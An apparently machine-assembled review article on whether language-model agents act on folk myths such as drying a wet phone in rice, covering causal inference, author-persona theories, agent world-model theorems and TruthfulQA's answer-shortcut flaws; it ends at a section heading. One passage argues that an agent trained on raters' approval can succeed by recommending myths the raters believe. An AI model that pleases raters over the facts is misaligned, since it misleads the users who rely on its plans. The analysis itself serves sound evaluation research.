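# Do Language Models Act on Folk Myths and Jokes as Causal Knowledge When Planning?

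## What it means for a model to act on a myth or a joke

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text and then writes new text. The collection includes textbooks and repair manuals, but also jokes, satire, folk remedies and errors that many people repeat in good faith. When people used these models mainly to answer questions, a myth in the training text did harm through wrong answers. Companies now also run language models as agents, which pursue a task over several steps by calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. An agent may also be able to use someone's credit card. It is fairly easy to test whether a model can say that a popular myth is false, but that doesn't show whether an agent will leave the myth out of its plans, and most of the available evidence on this second question is only indirect.

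### A wet phone and a bag of rice

Suppose someone drops a phone in the sink and asks an agent with a shopping account to save it. A common remedy on the web is to bury the phone in uncooked rice for a day or so. *Correlation is not salvation* (2015), an article from The Verge, traced the tip to photographers who kept film dry with rice in the 1940s. Some of the sources that recommend it are reputable. *Rescue A Drowned or Soaked Cell Phone, Laptop or Keyboard* (2007), from a technology column in the Journal of Accountancy, gave accountants the rice tip in the same serious tone as its advice to back up their data.

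Apple advises against putting a wet iPhone in rice because small particles of rice could damage the phone. It published this warning in a support note in January 2024, as Euronews' *Here's what to do if your iPhone gets wet* (2024) reported, and the warning was still on its support site when Ngo (2025) quoted it in *Best ways to save a wet phone* in November 2025. A reply in *iPhone liquid detect*, a thread on Apple's forum, copies out instructions to leave the phone in a dry place with some airflow for up to a day instead. Samsung, on a page it updated in April 2026, tells owners to switch the phone off at once and wipe it dry. For phones that are not water-resistant, Samsung also recommends an inspection at a service centre, and leaving the phone in a cool, well-ventilated spot if the owner cannot get there immediately. A sound plan for the agent is therefore to have the owner switch the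 phone off and leave it in moving air, without rice, and perhaps to book a repair appointment.

The agent's stated belief, meaning what it says is true when someone asks directly, can now vary separately from what it puts in the basket.

| | Buys rice for the phone | Buys no rice |
|---|---|---|
| **Says rice works** | The myth is in its answers and in its plans | It repeats the myth but plans without it |
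| **Says rice does not work** | It rejects the myth and spends money on it anyway | It answers and plans correctly |

A quiz on phone repair can only separate the rows of this table, because it tests what an agent says about the myth. An agent that rejects the myth but still buys the rice would get full marks. An agent that repeats the myth but never buys rice would fail, even though it would treat its owner's phone properly.

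Describing the columns requires a notion of belief based on conduct. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes one from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that believing a claim means being inclined to act in ways that would serve one's desires if the claim, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Similarly, an agent's acted-on belief is the claim about the world that best explains what it chooses to do. Because this definition involves goals as well as beliefs, a purchase is harder to interpret. Rice is cheap, so an agent that gave it a slim chance of helping could answer "no, rice doesn't work" and still buy a bag without contradicting itself.

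The question of whether a model acts on a myth or a joke hardly arises when the model only talks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that such models often assert one thing and then its opposite, with no obvious way to tell which assertion is the real belief. Agents give an observer more evidence of their beliefs, since their actions can contradict their words.

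There is some evidence on how closely models' choices match what they say. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, which they took to be the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-back responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. They did much worse for weaker models. This is some reason to trust what a strong model says it believes, but the models only stated their decisions, had no tools to call, and were not tested on popular myths. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues,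 2026) found that models acting as agents in simple grid worlds often represent the relevant information more reliably than their behaviour reflects it.

### From predicting text to buying things

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, at each point in the text. When the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

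Training teaches a language model to predict text accurately. After the words "I dropped my phone in the sink, so I put it in a bag of", the best prediction is "rice", and it would still be "rice" if rice ruined every phone. Even a debunking strengthens the connection a little. iFixit (2019), a publisher of repair guides, ended an article against the rice trick by conceding that the article would help link "wet phone" to "rice" in web searches. A model trained on the article also learns to predict the words that reject the remedy, so the net effect on the model is unclear.

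A repair technician and a prankster will finish the same sentence differently, so a model predicts text better if it can infer what sort of writer produced it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) makes this point about pretrained models generally: to predict a broad range of text, they must model the many kinds of speakers behind it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that inferring the speaker helps prediction because speakers are consistent. A model would need this ability to keep jokes apart from manuals, but the jokes would remain, because the model has learned to continue both the prankster's text and the technician's.

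In post-training, the next stage, developers shape the model into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists three methods: training on curated conversations, rewards from a second model that has learned human preferences, and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a theory from Marks and colleagues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. If that is right, the assistant inherits a good deal from those characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises this concern about the assistant's values, and it also applies to the assistant's ideas about what dries a phone. A curated conversation in which someone asks whether rice dries a phone can teach the model to answer "no". But the conversation may contain nothing about shopping for the phone's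 owner, and only experiments can establish whether the correction carries over to that task.

Developers turn the assistant into an agent by wrapping a program around the model. The program puts the task in the prompt with a list of tools, for example a web search and a shop's ordering system. When the model writes a tool call in the agreed format, such as an order for two kilos of rice, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and has the model continue. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished. A plan is also text that the model writes, typically a list of steps before or between the tool calls.

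The model produces the quiz answer and the purchase with the same weights and the same process of predicting tokens, but the preceding text differs. "Is it true that rice saves wet phones?" reads like the opening of a debunking article. A half-finished list of steps for rescuing a phone reads like a page of household tips, where rice is a likely next item. A model could therefore be right in one setting and wrong in the other without malfunctioning. The stakes are also higher when the model acts as an agent, because it works with limited human oversight and people have less chance to catch an error before it does harm.

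### Seeing an action and taking it

Rice belongs in the plan only if the causal claim behind it is true, meaning that putting a phone in rice changes the chance that it works. Rice and working phones often appearing in the same story is not enough. In probability notation, P(works | rice) is the chance that a phone works given that we saw its owner put it in rice, while P(works | do(rice)) is the chance that it works if someone intervenes by putting it in rice, whatever the owner would otherwise have done.

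Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, give an example with small numbers. A person is sick on half of all days. After a sick day the person visits the doctor with probability 0.8, and after a healthy day with probability 0.2. Out of 100 days, then, 50 are sick days and lead to 40 visits, while the other 50 lead to 10. Of the 50 visits, 40 follow a sick day:

P(sick | visit) = 40 / 50 = 0.8

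Now someone pays the person $100 to go to the doctor regardless. The visit no longer carries any information about health, and the chance of sickness is what it was to begin with:

P(sick | do(visit)) = 0.5

An agent that mistook the 0.8 for the effect of visiting doctors would try to keep people healthy by stopping them from going.

The mistake can change which action looks best, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* shows. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, but the banana has no effect on the migraine. Given the entry's probabilities, her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she does not. Suppose a banana is worth 1 point to her and a migraine is worth −20. If she plans from these observed frequencies,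 eating scores about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she gives up bananas. But deciding to eat a banana does not change her potassium level, so her chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way. Eating then scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat the banana. The entry takes from causal decision theory the rule that an agent should treat its own action as an intervention.

Most stories about rice are observational. An owner who buries a wet phone in rice also leaves it alone for a day, and so avoids switching it on too early, which is the surest way to ruin it. If the phone then works, the owner credits the rice. Jessa Jones, a repairer quoted by iFixit, says that drying the phone on the counter would have had the same lucky result, and that corrosion keeps spreading inside a phone that seems to have recovered.

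As *Correlation is not salvation* illustrates, putting a wet phone in rice might help it recover by making an impatient owner wait instead of pressing the power button. But an agent can get the owner to wait without rice, by telling them to keep the phone off. To plan well, it needs to know whether rice helps beyond the waiting.

Gazelle's *Water Damage Prevention and Recovery* (2014) comes closer to an answer because Gazelle, a company that buys used phones, chose what to put in each material. Its staff held nine phones under water for ten seconds, then sealed them in bags of various drying agents for 72 hours. Six switched on again, with no clear relation to the material. Only one phone was dried in uncooked rice, and it recovered partially after a battery swap. No phone was left in open air. In a second test, Gazelle dried wet sponges. Uncooked rice did worst of the seven materials, and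 a sponge left in open air did better than all of them. The ranking is rough because Gazelle used only one sponge per material, but it is consistent with Apple's advice.

### What the writer wants the reader to believe

Text that would mislead an agent about rice comes in several kinds, and they differ in what the writer is up to.

A misconception is a false claim that many people sincerely believe. The accountants' columnist believed the claim about rice and wanted readers to believe it too. Nothing in the column's tone or source reveals the error, so even readers who correctly judge that the columnist is sincere can avoid the error only by knowing or checking the facts about rice.

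Parents and friends pass folklore on as tradition. Somebody who writes "my grandmother swore by rice" may want the reader to believe the remedy, or only to know that the family used it. The rice trick is both folklore and a misconception, depending on who is passing it on. A reader can tell from the wording that the claim rests on custom, but not whether the custom works. Some customs do work, so a model that rejected every claim worded this way would lose sound advice as well.

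Satire consists of invented reports, written as news or scholarship, that mock something. For example, a mock news item might report that a hospital has opened a rice ward for drowned phones. The writer wants readers to smile at people's faith in rice, not to believe the ward exists. Sarcasm means saying roughly the opposite of what you mean and expecting the listener to notice, as in "Sure, put it in rice, that'll fix the cracked screen too." With both, the reader has to infer the intent from the framing, meaning the signs in or around a text that show how to take it, such as its source, its tone or an explicit disclaimer. Factual knowledge helps because absurdity is often the clue, but it helps less when the joke is about something the reader knows nothing about.

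A model can therefore be good at one of these skills and poor at the other. A high score on common misconceptions is weak evidence that the model can recognize a deadpan parody, and a model that is excellent at detecting irony may still act on the accountants' columnist's advice about rice.

### Training, retrieval and the user's own words

How a claim reaches a plan also matters. When an agent acts on a claim from training, it can't check the source or tone of the original document, because it has only what its weights retained. If the model learned a joke as fact during training, the later prompt may contain no sign of the error.

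In retrieval, the system fetches documents during the task and places them in the prompt. An agent that searches for help with a wet phone may get back the satirical hospital story. In principle this is the easier case, because the full page can show that the story is satire, but search tools often return short extracts, and a parody without its masthead looks much like news. AI search products have already presented forum jokes to the public as advice.

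A joke can also come from the user. Someone who types "great, order me a truckload of rice, that'll sort it" is probably venting. An agent that places the order has misunderstood the user, though it may know that rice won't help. The agent could have asked what the user meant, which it can't do with a joke in an old forum thread.

An agent may act on a myth because the user asked it to. If the owner writes "please buy rice for my wet phone", a well-behaved agent might mention Apple's warning against using rice and then buy it, since it is the owner's phone and the owner's money. The purchase shows that the agent follows instructions, but not whether it believes rice works. To test that belief, an experimenter has to ask the agent to save the phone without mentioning rice, and see whether it buys rice anyway. Even then, a single purchase is weak evidence because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating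 a Deception Detector for AIs* notes, different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour. The agent may expect the rice to work, or it may expect the owner to feel better for having tried something.

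## Theoretical arguments about learning causes from text

Theorists disagree about how much a model can learn about causes from text, which partly determines whether an agent expects rice to save a wet phone. Some argue that a model can only repeat the causal sentences it has read, true or false. Others argue that a model must distinguish kinds of writers to predict text well, which could help it separate jokes from facts. There are also proofs that an agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned how its environment works, but these proofs allow many errors with minor consequences, such as putting a wet phone in rice.

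### A score that ignores truth

Suppose that 100 sentences in the training text begin "To dry a wet phone, put it in", and that 70 of them continue with "rice" and 30 with "moving air". Training lowers a number called the loss, which for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual continuation. Over the 100 sentences the loss is

−70 log p(rice) − 30 log p(moving air)

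and it is lowest when p(rice) = 0.7 and p(moving air) = 0.3. The formula takes no account of whether rice dries phones, or of whether the 70 sentences came from sincere columnists or from comedians, as long as the model cannot tell them apart.

A model that had learned only these frequencies would tend to recommend whatever it had read most often. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) call this the classic view of language models and dispute it in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*.

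### Causal parrots

The causal hierarchy theorem gives another reason for pessimism. Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy ranks three kinds of questions, from lowest to highest: what we observe, what happens if we act, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. According to the theorem, observational data cannot settle questions about acting unless we add causal assumptions.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, point to a loophole: text can contain the missing assumptions. They use the well-known correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel Prizes. In a simplified version, a coin flip decides whether a country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate with probability 1/2 and, independently, wins many prizes with probability 1/2, while a poor country does neither. Every country that eats a lot of chocolate is then rich, so half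 of them win many prizes. But making a country eat chocolate does not make it rich, and its chance of winning stays at the overall 1/4:

P(many prizes | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many prizes | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

Nobody could work out the second number from figures on chocolate and prizes alone, but someone who also reads that wealth drives both and that chocolate has no effect on prizes can work it out without running an experiment.

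Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the training text contained the causal fact and repeating it after a matching question lowered the loss. They call such models causal parrots. A model that learns from statements in this way will also learn untrue ones. If the claims that chocolate feeds the brain or that rice pulls water out of a phone appear on enough pages, the model will repeat them too.

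The conjecture is hard to test. Zečević and colleagues say that proving it would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training text and showing that reciting them is the best way to lower the loss. They consider both practically infeasible. They tested only whether models give such facts as answers. GPT-4, the newest model they tried, correctly answered all 20 of their logic questions about chains of causes. They suspected that it had trained on an earlier version of their paper, but could not check. As long as nobody can search the training text thoroughly, a defender of the conjecture can claim that almost any correct answer was recited from it.

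One of their smaller observations is more useful here. They asked several models whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, and GPT-3 chose the metal. When they presented this answer as "what most people say, but in reality" and let GPT-3 continue, it said that the two weigh the same. The added words contain no physics, so GPT-3 could already produce the right answer, but it gave the popular error until the prompt read like a debunking. GPT-4 answered correctly without the added words.

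### Working out who is writing

The calculation with 70 and 30 sentences assumed that the model could not tell writers apart. Suppose instead that half the pages about wet phones come from repair guides, which continue with "moving air" 90 percent of the time, and half from household-tip sites, which continue with "rice" 90 percent of the time. A model that ignores the source can do no better than 50–50, at a loss of 1 bit per prediction. If it recognizes the source, its loss is

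−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Training therefore pushes the model towards working out who is writing, although nobody labelled the pages.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on 10,000 articles from a toy encyclopedia, with no author names. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Halfway through an article, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity) could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for the first type of author, 89 percent of its output was of that type.

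Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on such a mixture to have beliefs of its own, only those of whichever writer it is imitating. On this view, what an agent does about a wet phone depends on whose knowledge its plan draws on. He warns that real models only approximate this account, and that the evidence covers only a few narrow aspects of what writers believe and want.

A model that can tell writers apart still has to learn which of them are right. Joshi and colleagues propose that it can do this if accurate writers share traits, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call this shared profile a truthful persona.

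One experiment tested this idea with made-up arithmetic symbols, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false meaning (subtraction). Small networks were trained on equations labelled with the writer's name. In one version, some writers nearly always used the true meaning of every symbol, and others nearly always used the false one. The networks were then tested on new writers whose equations they had seen for three symbols but not for a fourth. If a new writer had been accurate on the three, the networks gave true answers for the fourth as well.

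In the other version, each established writer was accurate about only some of the symbols, with little overlap. The network now gave false answers for the most accurate newcomer, because the established writer most like this newcomer was wrong about the fourth symbol. Much of the web is like this version. For example, the accountants' columnist was right about backing up data but wrong about rice.

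Joshi and colleagues also gave Alpaca, a language model from 2023, further training on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. Human graders judged 32 percent of its answers to other questions in the benchmark truthful before this training and 58 percent after. Since the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, this suggests that the model had moved towards a generally truthful persona. However, on a second collection of misconceptions the share rose only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may have occurred because "no" is often the right answer in that benchmark.

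In the arithmetic networks, probes could detect both the true and the false answer before the network output either one. If large models work the same way, correcting a model about rice changes which answer it gives but leaves the myth in its weights, so another prompt could bring it back.

### A parody and an honest mistake

Author inference predicts that satirical and sincere pages will affect a model differently. If the model recognizes that the spoof news story about a hospital with a rice ward is satire, what it learns from the story should affect its output mainly when a prompt looks like satire, and seldom when someone asks for help with a phone. A deadpan parody has fewer signs of satire, so this protection is weaker.

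The same inference misleads the model about the accountants' columnist. The column reads like the work of a careful, well-informed person, which it mostly is, so its style makes the model more likely to believe the column's claim about rice. The model can still correct the error if repair guides contradict the columnist and it has learned that the guides are more reliable about phones. If every source that seems reliable repeats the error, the model cannot discover it from the text. Joshi and colleagues accept this limit, since their hypothesis implies that a model cannot extend truthfulness to contexts where its training text contains no true statements.

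We should therefore expect sincere errors to get into a model's advice more easily than satire does. This prediction is about what models write, and neither Andreas nor Joshi and colleagues tested it with satire or had a model carry out a plan. The prediction applies to agents only to the extent that their plans draw on the same writers as their answers.

### Learning to experiment by reading

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that much of what people write records someone acting. This is a reply to the parrots argument, which equates reading with passive observation. Experimental results in a scientific paper are still evidence from interventions, even for someone who only reads the paper. By the same reasoning, a model that reads Gazelle's report on drying phones learns what happened after someone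 chose where to put each phone.

They also make the more ambitious claim that a network can learn from such records how to run experiments of its own. An expert might start with a system of variables whose causal links are unknown, set each variable in turn to see how the others change, and then use the results to reach a goal. The experiments follow a fixed routine, so a network that imitates many such experts can copy them easily. After completing the routine on a new system, the network has all the information it needs to act well, and it could in principle have learned how to use that information.

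Lampinen and colleagues tested this with systems of five variables, A to E. In all the training systems, changing D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The network experimented, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations.

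Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, then played a game described in words. The player earns a reward for choosing the object that differs from the others in colour, shape or texture, but isn't told which property counts, and can alter objects to find out. In the prompt's four worked examples, the property that counted was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then identify the third, but only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The game is closer to an agent's work than a quiz is, although Chinchilla chose between actions described in text and had no tools to call.

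Explanations can lead a network to learn myths as well as real causes. In another version of the game, the rewarded object in training differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards alone did not determine which property mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. Stories about drying phones in rice are similarly ambiguous, because a phone that sits in rice also stays switched off. The stories often include the explanation that rice draws out the moisture, and the game suggests that a network would adopt this explanation as readily as a correct one.

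The method also requires a chance to experiment. An agent repairing software can test one fix after another, but an agent with a single wet phone cannot dry it both ways and compare, so it has to rely on what it has read. Lampinen and colleagues add that their systems were small and had no feedback loops. They expect models with some active training to be better at causal strategies than models trained only passively.

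### What a capable agent must have learned

Another group of arguments infers what an agent must have learned from what it can do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally linked variables. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. They assume that the regret stays small after a wide range of changes to the environment, including fixing any variable at a chosen value, shifting it, or picking between such changes at random. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no retraining. They also assume that the best decision depends on what the environment is like.

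Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, anyone who knows how the agent would decide after each change can reconstruct an approximate causal model. If P is the true probability of a variable's value given its direct causes, and P′ is the reconstructed one, then

|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when the regret is small. The proof mixes two changes at random and looks for the mixing probability at which the agent's decision flips. At that point both decisions are equally good, which pins down something about the environment. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the intuition. To control an outcome when anything may change, an agent must know what affects the outcome, what affects those things, and so on back up the chain.

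Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. However, the theorem has limits that matter for myths. The reconstruction covers only variables that influence the utility, and it can miss weak causal links when the regret is above zero. The theorem also doesn't cover decisions that affect the utility by changing the environment, such as drying a phone. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to these decisions.

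Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover actions that do change the environment. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. The agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ an estimate worked out purely from the agent's choices. Then

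|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. For example, one goal might be for an action to produce a certain result at most k times in n tries, and the other for it to produce that result more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to be met, so the value of k at which its choice switches shows roughly how often the action produces that result.

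For a result with P = 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 when n = 11 and at most 0.07 when n = 101. An agent that can manage long tasks must therefore make choices that fit the facts closely, except when results are rare. For P = 0.01 and n = 101, the limit on the error is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent could act as if the result never happens. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

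In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average. But the theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model of the environment, not what the agent knows in any deeper sense or whether it uses the model to plan. A competent agent could leave rice out of its plans and still tell people that rice works.

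The assumptions fit a wet phone badly, because its insides are hidden and a ruined phone cannot go back to being merely wet. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, drop the requirement that the agent sees everything, but need an environment that resets after each episode. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows hidden states, some randomness in the agent's choices, and agents that do well only on average. He finds that with hidden states, good performance no longer reveals the underlying rules, because different rules can look the same to the agent. Corrosion that ruins a phone months later does not affect an agent whose task ends when the phone switches on.

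### Myths that cost little

Nayebi's formula for a choice between two actions shows which myths a competent agent can afford. If w is the probability that the agent picks the worse action, its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is

δ = w × (difference between the two success rates) / (the better success rate)

Suppose that a wet phone recovers with probability 0.60 in moving air, 0.57 in rice, and 0.20 if it is switched on at once. An agent that always picks rice over moving air has a regret of (0.60 − 0.57) / 0.60 = 0.05. To have the same regret, an agent choosing between moving air and switching the phone on can make the wrong choice only 7.5 percent of the time. A limit on regret can therefore rule out frequent harmful errors while allowing a nearly harmless one every time. If the agent dries the phone in moving air and also buys a bag of rice, its success rate may not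 change, and the wasted money matters only if the goal includes a budget.

Myths can also persist because the agent's tasks rarely test them. If one task in a thousand concerns a wet phone, failing all of those tasks adds only 0.001 to the agent's average regret. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. So good results on software tasks, where a false belief about the code soon makes a program fail, are no evidence that the agent's beliefs about phones are correct.

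What the agent must learn also depends on who judges success. If developers train an agent on ratings from people who read its plans but never find out whether the phone recovered, the utility is the raters' approval, and the theorems require the agent to have learned what earns that approval. If the raters believe that rice dries out wet phones, the agent can do very well by recommending it.

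## Question-and-answer tests of common misconceptions

Raters who believe a myth will reward a model for repeating it, so a useful test of misconceptions has to grade answers against the evidence rather than popular opinion. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of this kind. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, superstitions and misconceptions. Models have improved a great deal on it since 2021, though some of that success may come from how the answers are worded. It also tests only what a model says is true, without giving the model a task to carry out.

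### Errors that training rewards

Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the text the model trained on. For example, plenty of text answers the question "What happens if you smash a mirror?" with seven years of bad luck, so a model that predicts text better may give that answer more often. The 70 sentences that recommended rice in the earlier loss calculation would also produce an imitative falsehood. In contrast, when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, the language model GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. Training does not reward this mistake, and a model that predicts text better will make it less often.

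Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions themselves, aiming for ones that some people would get wrong. They tried their questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model first.

TruthfulQA grades answers by a strict standard. A claim that holds only within a tradition, such as a statement about the character of Libras, counts as false. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model that always gave this answer would get a perfect score for truthfulness. TruthfulQA therefore also grades whether each answer is informative. An agent deciding what to do with a wet phone has no equivalent of "no comment", because leaving the phone alone is also a way of treating it.

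Only some of the questions are about causes. One example is "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" GPT-3 answered that coughing can help, which would be dangerous to act on. The non-causal questions include which relatives Californians may not marry and who really said a famous line. A model's overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well it does on the causal claims that could end up in a plan.

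### Scores in 2021 and since

In 2021 the best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human participant with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, which the model gave 21 percent of the time and the human 87 percent.

Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percent less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

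GPT-3 was used to select the questions, which partly explains its low score. But the GPT-Neo/J models were not used in the selection and showed the same trend. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in some questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these. Rewording the original questions made little difference, so the misconceptions, rather than the phrasing, seem to have caused most of the errors.

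These results are now out of date. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Lin, Chua and Evans reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human level on a revised version of the test. More capable models now tended to score higher, and even models without post-training seemed to improve with size. Models without post-training still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so much of the improvement probably comes from developers training the assistant to reject popular errors. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes a similar reversal, in which reasoning and truthfulness trade off in models below a critical size but improve together in larger ones, which now include all the leading models.

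TruthfulQA scores published for 2026 can be misleading. The top entry on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, at 66.9 percent. That is a small model, so the leaderboard probably lacks results for the strongest ones. Grading rules also affect scores. *TriEval* (2026) put 60 TruthfulQA questions to four models and asked for a single letter in reply. When asked what CERN did in 2012, Claude Haiku correctly chose the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scoring program marked it wrong because it answered in a full sentence.

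### Passing without reading the question

In the original test, models wrote their own answers, but many developers preferred a multiple-choice version that a program could grade. Each question had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, which were often paraphrases of each other. Suppose the options for the mirror question were "seven years of bad luck", "you will be unlucky for seven years", "bad luck will follow you" and "the mirror breaks". Anyone could pick the last option because it differs from the others, without any belief about mirrors or luck.

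The revised version from January 2025 gives each question one correct answer and one wrong answer that states the misconception, matched in format and length where possible. Lin, Chua and Evans doubted that models had been exploiting the old form, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the longer list. This is weak evidence, since random guessing scores 50 percent with two options and only about 20 percent with five.

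The new form has a similar problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the two choices without seeing the question, and it was right 83 percent of the time. They point out that a model that does see the question need not use such a shortcut. The small model may also have got part of its 83 percent by using what it knew about the world, since "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck" is recognizably false without the question.

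Chandak and colleagues recommend that models answer without seeing options and that a second model compare each answer with the reference answer. This format is also closer to an agent's situation. An agent planning how to save a wet phone has to come up with "moving air" itself, which is harder than choosing it over "rice" from a list.

### Six surface features

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled out the innocent explanation by ignoring what the answers mean. They took the 790 questions that have a two-choice version and described each of the 1,580 answers by six features:

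- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- how varied its words are

A logistic regression, which weighs these features and outputs a probability, then learned to separate true answers from false ones. It was right on 68.9 percent of the pairs it had not trained on, slightly above the leaderboard's top score. The two figures measure different things, since the leaderboard models read the questions, but a method that cannot detect whether an answer is about a mirror or a phone should not score that high.

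Most of the signal comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. When Namjoo and colleagues left out both negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2 percent.

They caution that this is not simply a defect, because a negative answer to a question about a myth is often right. Nothing in particular happens to people who smash mirrors, for example. A test made up entirely of myths therefore rewards negative answers. Its score cannot distinguish a model that can identify false beliefs from one that answers no to whatever sounds like folklore, including folk remedies that work. The test would also need true claims that sound like myths to tell the two apart.

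Namjoo and colleagues also built a cleaned version of the benchmark. Their program gives each pair of answers a score

b = Σ |β| × |Δ|

where Δ is the difference between the true and the false answer on one feature, in standard deviations, and β is the weight that the regression puts on that feature. The sum covers only the features on which the pair leans the same way as the dataset as a whole. Suppose that negation count has a weight of 0.6 and word count a weight of 0.1, and that true answers generally contain more negations and more words. A pair whose true answer is two standard deviations higher on negations but shorter than the false one then scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and its length adds nothing.

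The program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the regression and repeats this until the regression can barely separate true from false. It then puts back any pair that doesn't make them easier to separate. The cleaned set has 476 pairs, on which the six features give an accuracy of 52.2 percent. Fourteen open models, most of them small, rank in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one.

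The cleaning removes most of the pairs about superstitions and similar folk beliefs. Only 6 of the 22 pairs about superstitions remain, along with 6 of 21 about myths and fairy tales and 3 of 16 about nutrition, compared with 78 of 100 in the general category of misconceptions. This is probably because the correct answer to a question about a superstition is so often that nothing happens.

Negation can also mislead researchers who try to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. Namjoo and colleagues trained probes on nine small models, using TruthfulQA's answers as examples of true and false statements. They then tested the probes on 131 new pairs with the usual cues reversed, so that the true answer was a short, plain assertion and the false one was longer, hedged and full of negations. The probe on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in only 27 percent of these pairs, far worse than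 guessing. It reached 45 percent when trained on the cleaned set. Five of the nine probes improved clearly with the cleaned set, but the choice of training set made no clear difference on naturally worded pairs. Some of the probes had evidently learned to detect the wording typical of a debunking.

### Fifty myths about psychology

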